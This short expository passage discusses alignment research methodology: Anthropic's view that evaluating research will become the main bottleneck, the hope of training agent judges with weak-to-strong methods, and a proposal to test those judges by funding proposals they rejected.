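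Anthropic expects evaluating research to replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. It hopes researchers will eventually use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. This depends on whether methods that agents found on tasks with known answers also work on tasks without them, which is uncertain because the results on code and in production were mixed.

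A laboratory could test its judges directly by funding some of the proposals they rejected. If those studies turned out as useful as the ones the judges chose, the judges' taste would be adding little. Each study might take months, though, and for work such as forecasting deception, people would still have to judge how useful the results were.
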